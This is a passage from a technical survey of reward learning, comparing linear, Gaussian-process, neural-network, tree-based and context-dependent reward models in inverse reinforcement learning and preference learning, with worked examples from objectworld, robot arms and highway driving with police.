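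The search can also stop at a local optimum, because the objective can have several peaks once the kernel's parameters vary. The problem is worse for features such as raw distances, where the objectworld reward jumps at a threshold but the standard kernel is suited to smooth changes. For these features, Levine and colleagues passed each one through an S-shaped curve with an adjustable centre and steepness. When the curve becomes steep, moving its centre barely changes the objective, so the search tends not to correct a misplaced threshold. They restarted the search from several random points to reduce this risk.

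### The objectworld test

Levine and colleagues tested the algorithm on 32 by 32 objectworlds, using demonstrations that were 8-step paths sampled from a maximum entropy expert. They repeated each test with 8 random environments and evaluated each learned reward in 4 new ones.

With 16 or more paths, the Gaussian process consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, including in the transfer environments. Sixteen paths contain at most 128 steps, so they covered no more than about an eighth of the squares. Linear maximum entropy IRL improved with more paths but remained worse, even with a prior that favoured sparse weights. It did even worse with raw distances, because a weighted sum of distances can't represent the thresholds either. The Gaussian process kept its accuracy when the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, which gave it 768 yes/no features, most of them irrelevant.

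Both methods use the same model of the expert, so the difference in their results comes from how they represent the reward. The size of that difference depends on the test. Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and they expected linear maximum entropy IRL to perform about equally well when given features that make the reward linear.

### Neural networks

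Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner replaced the weighted sum with a neural network in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Linear maximum entropy IRL, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches with a single weight vector, compares demonstrated and expected feature counts. The network version compares visits to states instead. Let μ_D(s) be the average number of visits to state s in the demonstrations, and E[μ(s)] the number that the current model expects. The derivative of the log-probability of the demonstrations with respect to the reward of s is μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]. By the chain rule, the gradient for any network parameter θ is

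Σ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂r(s)/∂θ,

where the sum runs over states. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, supplies the second factor. If the reward is linear, ∂r(s)/∂wᵢ is just the feature φᵢ(s), and the sum reduces to demonstrated minus expected feature counts.

In the courtyard, one in ten demonstrated trips crossed the two lawn squares, while a model with even odds predicts that half would. Each lawn square therefore has a visit difference of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. For a linear reward, the differences for the two squares add up to the earlier gradient of −0.8. For a network, training uses the −0.4 at each square to adjust the parameters so that the output there falls.

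A small network is enough for a sign reversal. The unit max(0, x + y − 1) equals 1 when both yes/no features are 1 and 0 otherwise, so

r = −2x + 3·max(0, x + y − 1)

reproduces the objectworld reward. Nobody has to supply the product xy, but training has to find suitable parameters, and the log-probability no longer has a single peak.

On objectworld, with 30% of the demonstrated actions chosen at random, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to reach the same accuracy. It also overfitted slightly more as the number of irrelevant features grew. Its advantage is that the time needed to compute a state's reward doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, whereas a Gaussian process has to compare the state with every inducing point.

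The ranking changed on a second benchmark, Binaryworld. Each square is randomly red or blue, and nine yes/no features record the colours of a square and its eight neighbours. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Turning one square blue therefore raises the reward if three of the other eight are blue, lowers it if four are, and raises it again if five are.

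Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the network learned this reward accurately, while the Gaussian process needed many more demonstrations. The Gaussian process needed more because its kernel rates a pattern with four blue squares and one with five as similar when they differ in a single square, although their rewards are opposite. Two patterns with four blue squares can differ in eight places and have the same reward. A network can count the blue squares in one layer and apply a curved function to the count in the next. Choi and Kim's conjunctions also did badly, since 126 patterns have four blue squares and another 126 have five.

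Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested the network with only the objects or colours on each square as input, so it had to learn the spatial features itself. It needed more demonstrations but approached the accuracy of a network given ready-made features.

### Avoiding repeated planning

The methods described so far solve the planning problem again after every change to the reward, because each update depends on how an agent with that reward would behave. This is practical on a grid but not for a robot with many joints. Two later methods train a policy alongside the reward and learn from samples of the policy's behaviour.

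Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimates the normalising sum Z in the maximum entropy model from trajectories that the current policy generates. Each trajectory ζ has the weight exp(R(ζ))/q(ζ), where q(ζ) is the probability that the policy produces it. If the courtyard policy takes each route half of the time and the current lawn weight is −1.1, the paved route gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and the lawn route gets e^(−2.2)/0.5 ≈ 0.22. The paved route therefore has 90% of the total weight, which is also its probability under full planning. The algorithm updates the reward with these weighted samples, improves the policy a little under the new reward, and repeats. The estimate becomes unreliable if the policy rarely produces trajectories with high reward.

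Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, turns the problem into classification. A classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the expert rather than from the learner's policy π:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

The policy is trained with f as its reward to produce actions indistinguishable from the expert's. The policy and f can each be updated before the planning problem is completely solved. The reward plays a different role here than in the related method of Ho and Ermon, which, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), aims to recover a policy that matches the expert's trajectories.

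If training succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than 50% accuracy, so f(s,a) = log π(a|s). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward perfectly explains the behaviour of a maximum entropy expert, whatever the true reward is. But it may not transfer to a changed environment. In the courtyard, it rewards the robot for turning towards the paving, and it would still do so after the gardener closed part of the path. The same paper notes that adversarial IRL recovers the true reward only under strong conditions, such as deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state.

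### Learning from preference queries

Preference queries remove planning from the fitting step. The learner only has to add up the rewards along two given trajectories and compare the totals. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a person prefers trajectory A to B and the model had given that answer probability P, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the reward of state s is

(1 − P)(n_A(s) − n_B(s)),

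where n_A(s) and n_B(s) count the visits to s. Backpropagation passes these differences through a network, just as it does with demonstrated and expected visits. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for this in 2017. Most later work, according to Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, follows their scheme of collecting comparisons and updating the reward while the agent is still learning to act.

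A Gaussian process can learn from fewer answers if the number of features is small. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses one to model the reward of a whole trajectory as a function of a few summary features, such as average speed and the smallest distance to another car. The probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B is Φ((R(A) − R(B))/(√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise in the answers. Given the answers, the distribution over rewards is no longer Gaussian, so the paper approximates it with a Gaussian centred on its peak.

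Summary features limit which interactions the learner can detect. Two trips can have the same high average speed and include one police car each, even if one driver passed the police car slowly and the other passed it at full speed. Any reward function of those two numbers gives both trips the same reward.

Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so the choice of questions matters. Bıyık and colleagues choose the query with the largest value of

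H(answer) − E[H(answer | R)],

where H is entropy. The first term is high when the model can't predict the answer, and the second is low when the person would find the question easy. If the model is split between two rewards that give opposite, confident answers, the question is worth almost a full bit. If the two trajectories are equally good under every plausible reward, the answer is a coin toss and the question is worth nothing.

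They tested the method in two simulated tasks with two and four features. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than a linear reward model did. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it.

In a user study, ten people taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf by comparing shots. Each person privately assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets, and the robot's only features were the speed and angle of the shot. Each method used 15 queries.

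| Method | Accuracy on new questions | Rating of the robot's best shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The linear reward failed because its best shot always lies at an extreme of speed and angle, so it can never favour a shot at a target in the middle. A weighted sum with squared terms could also represent this curved effect and favour a middle speed and angle, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from interactions. The accuracy figures are also imprecise because there were only five test questions per person.

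### Decision trees

A tree is more flexible than a weighted sum and easier to interpret than a neural network. FIRL used regression trees to build features from demonstrations. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) instead learned a tree from preference queries and used it directly as the reward. Bewley and colleagues refined that method, which works in four stages.

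1. It ignores the individual steps and uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate one total reward for each trajectory.
2. It spreads each total evenly over the trajectory's steps. The reward of a leaf is the average over all the steps that fall into it.
3. It grows the tree one split at a time. Each split compares one feature with a threshold, and the method chooses the split that corrects the most wrongly predicted preferences.
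4. It prunes splits that contribute little.

Bewley and colleagues tested the trees on three simulated aircraft tasks, with 1,000 error-free artificial preferences over 200 trajectories. They measured loss as each agent's shortfall from an agent trained on the true reward, as a share of a random policy's shortfall. The median loss was 12% for trees and 0% for neural networks in formation flying, and 5% and 1.4% in landing. The true reward for formation flying was linear, and they suggest that trees may come closer to networks as the true reward becomes less linear, though three tasks are too few to establish this.

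The tree for the third task, chasing another aircraft, had 17 leaves. It showed that the learner had found the altitude of 50 below which the true reward drops sharply. But the learner had also mistakenly treated all distances below 43.3 the same, although the ideal distance was 20. Bewley and colleagues could trace any leaf back to the answers behind it. For example, 49 preferences compared a trajectory that had dropped below the altitude limit with one that had visited the neighbouring leaf, and all 49 favoured the one that stayed above the limit.

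*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) uses soft trees. Each node sends an input left with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of all the input's features. The reward is the average over the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Because this average changes smoothly with the parameters, backpropagation can train the whole tree at once.

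Kalra and Brown's experiment with a cart that balances a pole involved a strong interaction. The true reward was 1 if the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright, and 0 otherwise, so the interaction contrast is 1. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart left the track, and the tree learned to use the angle and largely ignore the position. A policy trained on the tree's single most likely path scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting position. When the cart started near the edge, it scored about 8, compared with 172 for a policy trained on the true reward. A neural network reward failed in the same way, with a score of about 21. A flexible reward can therefore miss an interaction that the data don't reveal, but with the tree, Kalra and Brown could see the omission before they trained any policy.

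Soft trees were less successful on Atari games. In Breakout, the average score over the middle half of the runs was at most 29 with a tree and 49 with a neural network. In Beam Rider, the figures were 95 and 255. In both games, the trees did best when the reward was an average over all leaves, which a person can't trace to a single path.

### Reading off an interaction

Anyone can measure the interaction between two features in a learned reward, even in a neural network, by evaluating the reward at four combinations of the features' values and calculating the contrast. Finding the interactions is harder. With 128 features there are 8,128 pairs, and the contrast for each pair can depend on the values of the other 126 features.

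A Gaussian process narrows the search for interactions by learning a relevance for each feature, and a neural network has no comparable summary. If only five features have a relevance well above zero, only ten pairs are left to check. But the relevances don't distinguish an interaction from separate effects, since both colours would also need high relevance if the true reward were x + y. A person still has to evaluate or plot the reward to tell which it is.

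A tree with one feature per split shows the most about how features interact. Two features can interact only if they appear on the same path from the root to a leaf, and a person can compare the leaves to see whether they do and how. The leaves of the ideal objectworld tree give the contrast of 3 directly. A tree for the reward x + y would also put both features on one path, but its leaves of 0, 1, 1 and 2 give a contrast of zero, so the features don't interact.

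This advantage shrinks when trees are deep or their splits mix features. Kalra and Brown found a soft tree with four levels of splits hard to interpret. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses one feature per split because rules that combine many features are far harder to read. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) offers a possible remedy, a training penalty that makes a few features dominate each soft split, but applies it to trees that choose actions, not to reward trees.

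### Guarantees for general rewards

Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations relies on the reward being a weighted sum of features, and some recent theory still makes this assumption. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, restricts its statistical guarantees to rewards that are linear in a finite list of features.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a guarantee for general classes of functions. Its method first uses a classifier to estimate the probability of each action in each state. Repeated regressions then calculate a long-run value Q for each action, using the logarithm of those probabilities in place of a reward. Finally, a simple formula turns Q into the reward. The method can use any classifier and any regression method, including neural networks.

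The result depends on three main assumptions.

- **Behaviour.** The expert chooses actions as in the maximum entropy model, and the amount of randomness is known.
- **Normalisation.** In every state, the analyst already knows some average of the reward over actions. The simplest case is a "do nothing" action whose reward is known to be zero.
- **Coverage.** The data include enough of the states and actions that the normalisation refers to, and the expert takes every action with at least some probability p.

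Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average error in the reward after n observed steps is then at most of order

C/(1 − γ) · (ε + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(p·n))).

C measures coverage, d_Q and d_π measure the flexibility of the functions used in the two stages, and ε is the error that remains in the regressions even with unlimited data. Halving the rest of the error takes four times as much data. The last term shows that a consistent expert is hard to learn from. If the probability of the rarest action falls from 10% to 0.1%, the learner needs 100 times as many observations to keep that term the same.

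The normalisation is a serious restriction for the rewards in this field. In objectworld, every action in a given square earns the same reward, so the average over actions is the reward itself, which the analyst would have to know in advance. With a wrong normalisation, the method still returns a reward that explains the expert's behaviour and ranks policies correctly in the same environment, but that reward may rank them incorrectly if the environment's dynamics change. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the analyst wants to learn how rewards differ between actions and already knows the reward for one action.

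The paper's simulations met that condition, with continuous states and one action worth zero. The reward recovered from 2,500 trajectories had a correlation of 0.73 with the true reward.

The error in this bound is also an average over the situations the expert visits, so it can be small while the reward is badly wrong in rare ones. Suppose an expert can reach S states, and the rarest appears in a demonstration with probability q. A proof in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) indicates that about log(S/δ)/q demonstrations are enough to include every one of these states at least once with probability 1 − δ. With 1,024 states, a rarest state that appears in 1% of demonstrations, and 95% confidence, this is about 1,000 demonstrations. Experts avoid harmful combinations such as "colour 1 only", so the situations that would reveal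 a sign reversal are often among the rarest.

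## Can a feature's weight depend on context?

Between fixed weights and a fully flexible function lies a compromise, which keeps the weighted sum but lets the weights change with the context c:

r(s) = Σ wᵢ(c)φᵢ(s).

The context can be anything the preference might depend on, such as the weather or the presence of police. For the driver, speed has the weight w(c) = 1 − 2c, where c is 1 near police and 0 elsewhere, so the weight is −1 near police and +1 elsewhere. A person can still read the reward as one list of weights for each context.

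### What the form can express

Rewards with a product term for each pair of features are a special case. With features x₁, …, xₖ,

Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ = Σᵢ (wᵢ + Σⱼ>ᵢ wᵢⱼxⱼ) xᵢ.

The bracket is the weight of feature i, and the features later in the list are its context. The order of the list is arbitrary. In objectworld, −2x + 3xy can mean that colour 1 has the weight −2 + 3y, or that colour 1 has a fixed weight of −2 and colour 2 has the weight 3x. Both descriptions give the same rewards, so the designer chooses which feature to call the context.

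Context-dependent weights can represent any reward if the context can be the whole state, just as one indicator feature per state can. They only help a learner if there are few contexts or if the weights vary with context in a simple way.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for linear rewards also still holds for any trip in which the context stays the same, because w(c) is then constant. If the context can change during the trip, feature totals no longer determine the reward. Suppose the courtyard owner subtracts 1 point for a dry lawn square and 4 for a waterlogged one. After discounting, a robot that crosses two dry squares loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 points, but it loses 0.9 + 4 × 0.81 = 4.14 if the second square is waterlogged. The learner therefore needs separate totals for dry and wet lawn. With 15 features and 10 contexts, it needs 150 totals and 150 weights, and it has little data for estimating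 those that belong to a rare context.

### Calibrated features

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that context changes how much a feature matters but not what the person values. For example, a robot arm can pass directly over a cold stove but should stay well away from a hot one, and its owner puts safety ahead of efficiency in both cases. Their reward is

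r(s) = Σ θᵢ φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s).

The weights θᵢ are fixed. Each calibrated feature φ′ᵢ is a small neural network that takes the original feature and the full state and returns a number between 0 and 1. For example, the calibrated stove distance should increase with the actual distance when the stove is hot, but stay constant when it is off. The network also has to learn which part of the state is the relevant context, because that isn't specified.

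A calibrated feature can also change shape with context, which a context-dependent weight on the original feature can't do. In the simulated preference for stove distance, distance and heat both run from 0 to 1. At half heat, the calibrated feature is 0 up to a distance of 0.58 and reaches its maximum at 0.87. At full heat, it is 0 up to 0.73 and reaches its maximum at 1. The reward is an example of Bacchus and Grove's sum over groups of features, where each group contains one feature and its context.

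The robot learns the reward in two stages. It first uses contextual feature queries, showing a person two states and asking in which one the robot better respects a single feature, given the context. The person can also answer that the states are equal. The robot uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn a calibrated feature from these answers, giving "equal" answers ten times the weight of the others because they show where a feature has stopped mattering. In the second stage, the robot asks ordinary preference queries about whole states and fits the weights θᵢ.

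Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm carries an object over a tabletop, with distance from a stove as a feature in each. They compared the method with a multi-task method, which learns one shared neural representation from questions about many different reward functions. Each method first received 300 questions of its own type, and then 5 or 10 preference queries about a new reward. The table gives the percentage of new pairs of states that each method ranked correctly when all three features depended on context.

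| Object | Other two features | Calibrated / multi-task, 5 queries | Calibrated / multi-task, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of varying weight | Height above table, distance from laptop | 80.8 / 74.2 | 84.8 / 77.3 |
| Cup of varying fullness | Angle of cup, distance from laptop | 80.7 / 71.4 | 82.4 / 72.6 |
| Utensil of varying sharpness | Distance from person, pointing at person | 79.3 / 75.4 | 82.3 / 77.5 |

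When only one feature depended on context, the advantage ranged from 5.3 to 14.9 percentage points. The paper's claim of up to 15% better performance is based on the largest gap. In that experiment, the calibrated method was given the feature that context affected, and all 100 of its first-stage questions were about that feature. The multi-task method was not given this information. The simulated person's true reward was also a weighted sum of calibrated features, which is the form the calibrated method assumes.

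Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also claim in their abstract that the method needs 10 times fewer preference queries than the baselines for the same accuracy. That figure covers only the second stage. If one method needs 5 preference queries and the other needs 50, and both come after 300 earlier questions, the totals are 305 and 350. The saving grows when a person teaches several rewards, because the calibrated features can be reused. For ten rewards, the totals would be 350 and 800.

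In one study, 12 people each answered 100 contextual feature queries about distance from a person and 100 about distance from a stove. They then inspected the original feature and three calibrated versions, and rated how well each captured their preference, from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 for the original feature, and 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7 for the versions calibrated with 25, 50 and 100 queries. So people can answer these questions, and about 50 per feature were enough here. The study didn't include the second stage, so it doesn't show how well a complete reward would match what the participants wanted.

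### Fading a feature and reversing it

The stove example only requires a feature to fade. A simple way to model this is to multiply the feature by an importance m(c) that is never negative. Like the positive factor in utility independence, this multiplier can't reverse the feature's effect, though it can reduce it to zero. Near police, the closest the feature's weight can get to the driver's −1 is 0, so the agent has no reason to slow down for a patrol car.

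The designer can sometimes avoid this limit by putting the multiplier on the other feature. The driver's reward is x − 2xy, where x is speed and y is police. The designer can give speed a fixed weight of +1 and police a weight of −2 with an importance equal to x, so that police matter only when the driver is going fast. No multiplier is negative, but speeding still earns +1 without police and −1 with them. This works only if police have their own term in the reward and the designer recognises the reversal first.

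A general reshaping function can represent the reversal directly. For the driver, let the calibrated speed φ′ be 0 when driving fast near police, 0.5 when driving slowly anywhere, and 1 when driving fast without police. The reward 2φ′ − 1 then gives the intended values of −1, 0 and +1. A calibrated feature in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' method could take these values of φ′ because their network can return any number between 0 and 1.

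Their experiments don't test this ability, because all seven simulated relationships between a feature and its context change how much the feature matters, and none changes its direction. The participants' descriptions of their own preferences were similar. Several of the 12 said that a blunt utensil could come closer to a person than a sharp one, but nobody said that a blunt one should be close. This is only weak evidence that reversals are rare, because the experimenters had suggested a general preference before asking for the descriptions.

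Whether the robot learns a reversal also depends on the questions. Suppose someone wants the robot to keep a knife far away but bring a spoon within reach. The clearest evidence comes from questions in which the robot holds the spoon in both states. If the four utensils in the study appear equally often and independently in each state, only about 6% of random questions will show the spoon twice. For the stove, which had eight heat levels, fewer than 2% would show it switched off in both states. The wording could also mislead people. Someone asked which state better respects "distance from the person" might choose the larger distance even for the spoon.

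Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their learned features didn't become irrelevant, as they should have, when the stove was off or the cup was empty. They attribute this failure to choosing questions at random, which can leave important regions uncovered. The problem is severe here because the simulated preferences change abruptly at exactly zero heat or fullness, and a random value from a continuous range is almost never exactly zero. Random questions could also miss a reversal confined to a rare context. In another failure, the calibrated laptop distance for a full cup was low almost everywhere, so it barely distinguished safe positions from unsafe ones. They saw neither problem in the user study, where the contexts came from a short list of discrete values. The method also needs base features that people can interpret, whether a person taught them or a designer wrote them.

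Several methods use more than choices between two states. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* asks people which features they prefer as well as which example. Hwang et al. (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, have people give reasons for their choices, and report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when conditions differ from training. A reason such as "because police are nearby" could reveal a reversal that the choice alone leaves ambiguous. Merker, Walker and Bobu, in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, detect features that the demonstrations leave underspecified so that the robot can ask about them. People can also state the rule directly. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) translates stored rules and context information into weights for a navigation policy, so the robot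 doesn't have to infer the rule from comparisons.

### When the context is a person's mood

Sometimes a feature's weight depends on context that isn't visible in the current state. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver who slows down to let another car merge, becomes frustrated, and blocks the next car that tries. A learner with one set of weights treats the change as noise. The paper's model instead has several modes, such as cooperative and competitive, each with its own linear reward.

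Ordinary preference queries can't always reveal these modes. Imagine a person whose weight on speed is w in one mood and −w in the other, with each mood equally likely at every question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two trajectories differ by one unit of speed, the person picks the faster one with probability

½ · 1/(1 + e^(−w)) + ½ · 1/(1 + e^w) = ½.

The result is the same for every w, so two strong and opposite preferences look exactly like indifference.

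Basu and colleagues handle this by asking questions in sequence. Each sequence starts with a driving clip that sets the mood. The person chooses between two continuations, then between two continuations of the chosen one. The probability of entering mode j depends on what happened in the previous clip ζ. With two modes and no prior tendency towards either, it is proportional to exp(βⱼ·φ(ζ)), where φ(ζ) contains the clip's features and βⱼ is another set of weights to learn. This lets the learner connect a change in preference with the preceding event. A feature's weight can have opposite signs in different modes, so the model can represent a reversal.

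With simulated drivers, the method recovered both sets of reward weights, learning the more frequent mode faster. It learned the rules for switching modes more slowly. With ten real people, the two modes were nearly the same. Each person's weights generally pointed in the same direction in both modes, and the average reward differed by only 6% to 12%. People rated driving produced by the learned weights higher than driving produced by altered weights, but their ratings didn't depend significantly on the mode. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for different preferences, and that their simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. The study found no reversal between modes, but it wasn't a demanding test for one.

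### Ignoring a feature in some contexts

*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studies features that matter in some contexts and should be ignored in others. A self-driving car should usually ignore a neighbouring car that slows down, since that car may only be turning. At a pedestrian crossing, the same braking can be a sign of someone the self-driving car can't see. The method applies to classification and imitation, not reward learning, but it amounts to an importance multiplier of 0 or 1.

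People mark which features matter in a small share of the training examples, and a model learns to predict these marks for the rest. A second model then learns the task with the features marked as irrelevant blanked out or scrambled. This worked well in three tests.

- **Bird photographs.** The background was often misleading, but it helped when the bird was blurred. Accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 67% with standard training to 73%, with marks on only 10% of the images. Methods that knew the context of every image did no better.
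- **A simulated car climbing a hill.** The previous action was useful only where the speed reading was noisy. The average score was −139.5, compared with −170.4 for the best alternative.
- **Real traffic data from Waymo.** The error in predicting a vehicle's path fell from 0.817 to 0.774 on scenes from which the researchers had removed all the road users that people considered irrelevant.

Ghosal and colleagues also analyse a feature whose correlation with the right answer is positive in a common context and negative in a rare one. Standard training relies on the common pattern and does worse than chance in the rare context. Their method ignores the feature in the rare context, which avoids the harm but loses information, since a negative correlation is still useful for prediction. Training a separate model for each context can use that correlation, but the rare context's model has to learn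 from that context's data alone. If the common context makes up a share p of the data, the bound on that model's error is larger by a factor of order 1/√(1 − p), or about 10 when p is 99%. Ignoring the feature can therefore be the better choice when data from the rare context are scarce.

### Scoring language-model responses

Developers face a similar choice when they train a language model with rewards for several criteria. A common reward for response y to prompt x is Σ w_g R_g(x,y), where R_g is the score on criterion g. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) makes each weight inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its criterion's scores, then doubles the weight for covering the right topics. If topic scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and length scores 0.2, the final weights are 0.8 and 0.2 for every prompt.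 But a long answer may suit a request for an essay and be wrong for a yes/no question. The length score can account for this itself, as a calibrated feature does, if it measures whether the length suits the prompt. If it is only a word count, its weight would have to depend on the prompt.

Much of the recent work on changing weights adjusts them over the course of training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) found that weights that adapt during training consistently beat fixed ones. *SAW* (2026) also reports consistent gains from adjusting each criterion's contribution according to how much its scores vary, because a criterion that the model has nearly mastered adds mostly noise. *APEX* (2026) makes a similar case for image generation. In all three, the weights follow the progress of training, so the gains don't show whether weights should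 differ between prompts. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* varies the weights by user instead. Weisz, Goldenberg and Sluzhaev, in *Dynamic Reward Synthesis via Contextually Weighted*, do propose weighting each attribute by the context of the input. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) optimises for the worst-case weights. When the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the worst-case weighted sum is the lowest of the scores, so a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another. This reward is non-linear, but raising one score while the others stay the same never lowers it, so it contains no sign reversal.

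## What happens in driving?

Driving is the most common test of linear and non-linear reward functions. Linear rewards fail clearly in simulators designed so that a feature raises the reward in some situations and lowers it in others. They predict people's behaviour in recorded traffic fairly well, partly because designers build the important interactions into the features.

### Speeding near police

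Levine and colleagues tested learning methods in a driving simulator where a fast driver should slow down near police. The simulated highway has three lanes, and all the other vehicles move at the same constant speed. Each of these vehicles is a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The true reward favours driving as fast as possible, except that it penalises going more than twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle.

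The features recorded the agent's speed and lane, and its distance to the nearest vehicle of each kind, ahead and behind. None of them combined speed with distance to police. Levine and colleagues compared their Gaussian-process method with linear maximum entropy IRL and with FIRL, which uses a tree to build conjunctions of features. The demonstrations were each 32 steps long and came from a simulated expert who made some mistakes.

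With yes/no features for each distance, the Gaussian process did modestly better than the other methods on the training highway, but much better on new highways. With raw distances, the linear method did poorly even on the training highway. Levine and colleagues concluded that the older methods had learned a reasonable reward for the training highway but expressed it in terms of the wrong features.

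A linear reward can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that traffic, including the police car, moves at 1 car-length per step, and the agent can drive at 1 to 4 car-lengths per step. The agent is near the police car when it is within two car-lengths of it, behind or ahead. An agent at speed v therefore takes 4/(v − 1) steps to pass through this stretch, which is 4 steps at speed 2 and 1⅓ steps at speed 4.

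With yes/no features, a linear reward can score each speed separately. Suppose it gives 0, 2, 2.5 and 3 points per step for speeds 1 to 4, and adds 2 points per step near police. The table compares each way of passing with driving at full speed on an empty road, ignoring discounting.

| Speed near police | Steps near police | Gain per step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1⅓ | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | 2.7 |
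| 3 | 2 | 2.5 + 2 − 3 = 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 4 |
| 1 | Never passes | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | Falls at every step |

The agent slows to speed 2 near police and speeds up afterwards, as the expert does. But it slows down because it is rewarded for being near police. A learner that matches feature totals could easily arrive at such a reward, since an expert who slows down near police also spends more time near them. On a new highway where it could avoid the police car, the agent would seek it out, while the expert would keep clear and drive faster.

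Even this imitation fails when speed is a single feature worth 1 point per unit. If the bonus for being near police is below 3 points, the agent does best to pass at full speed. If the bonus is above 3, it does best to stay beside the police car at speed 1 forever. No bonus makes passing at speed 2 the best choice. The calculation leaves out most of the simulator's features, so it illustrates a possible cause of the results but doesn't prove that the learned rewards worked this way.

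The Gaussian process performed about as well when a person provided the demonstrations as it had with the simulated expert. The person's driving was imperfect, but the Gaussian process still recovered the preference more accurately than the other methods. A second rule, which penalised speeding in the right lane instead of near police, also gave similar results.

### Good predictions, poor driving

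Levine and colleagues had tested FIRL on a similar highway a year earlier. Boosting performed poorly there with a driver who avoided speeding in the right lane. Levine and colleagues also tested a driver who avoided speeding near police.

| Method | Actions mispredicted | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 24.2% | 2.376 |
| Boosting, started from one speed feature | 24.8% | 2.538 |
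| Maximum margin planning (linear) | 27.2% | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method (linear) | 39.3% | 1.055 |
| Random baseline | 41.4% | 1.053 |

Maximum margin planning chooses weights so that the expert's path scores higher than the alternatives by a clear margin. Its misprediction rate was only 3 percentage points higher than FIRL's, but its car drove a short distance and then slowed to the speed of traffic. Boosting predicted actions almost as well as FIRL and kept up a high speed, but its car often sped near police. Levine and colleagues found this by watching the car drive; neither the prediction score nor the average speed would have revealed it.

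Choi and Kim ran their own version of the police task. Their expert drove as fast as possible but avoided speeds 3 and 4 within a distance of 2 from a police vehicle. The learner had 31 yes/no features: four for speed, three for lane and 24 for the distance to each kind of vehicle. Their method, which searches over lists of conjunctions, did better than FIRL and slightly worse than the Gaussian process. The rewards learned by their method and by the Gaussian process looked very similar to the true one, while FIRL's looked very different.

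FIRL can represent the interaction between speed and police, so its failure shows that a flexible reward function isn't enough. Noisy demonstrations can't explain the failure, because Choi and Kim's expert followed the optimal policy. Their highway test compared only non-linear learners, so it doesn't show how much worse a linear one would do.

### Teaching the carpool lane

In the police task, the learner learned from whatever demonstrations it received. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) added a teacher who could choose demonstrations to suit the learner. Their simulated car moves forward along a short road and can steer left or right. The eight features record stones, grass, cars, pedestrians, carpool lanes and police on the current square, and cars and pedestrians on the square ahead.

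In the first experiment, driving in the carpool lane always earned a reward of −1. A linear learner that started out knowing how to avoid cars and stones also learned to stay out of the carpool lane. In the second, driving in the carpool lane earned +1 when police were absent and −5 when they were present. The linear learner made no progress on the road with the carpool lane and police.

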